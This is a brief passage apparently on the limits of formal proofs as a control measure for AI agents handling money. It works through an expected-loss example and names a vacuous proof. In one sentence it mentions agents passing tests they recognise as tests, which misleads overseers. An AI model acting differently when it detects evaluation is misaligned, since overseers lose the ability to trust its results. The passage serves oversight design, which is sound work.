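A sound proof can increase the expected loss if people respond by trusting an agent with more. Without a proof, the company might let its agent control £10,000, with a 10 per cent chance of losing it all. Suppose a proof cuts that chance to 2 per cent, all of it due to flaws in the trusted base, and the director then raises the sum to £100,000. The expected loss rises from £1,000 to £2,000. The proof reduces the expected loss only if the new sum is less than five times the old one.

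A worthless proof is worse still, as with the PocketFlow workflow whose policy held only because its list of tool calls was empty. But overseers without a proof can also be overconfident, for example after an agent passes many tests that it recognises as tests. A proof at least has premises that others can inspect. The company can keep this benefit by setting the cap according to the least certain premise, such as whether the agent has another route to the bank, and leaving it there however convincing the theorem looks.
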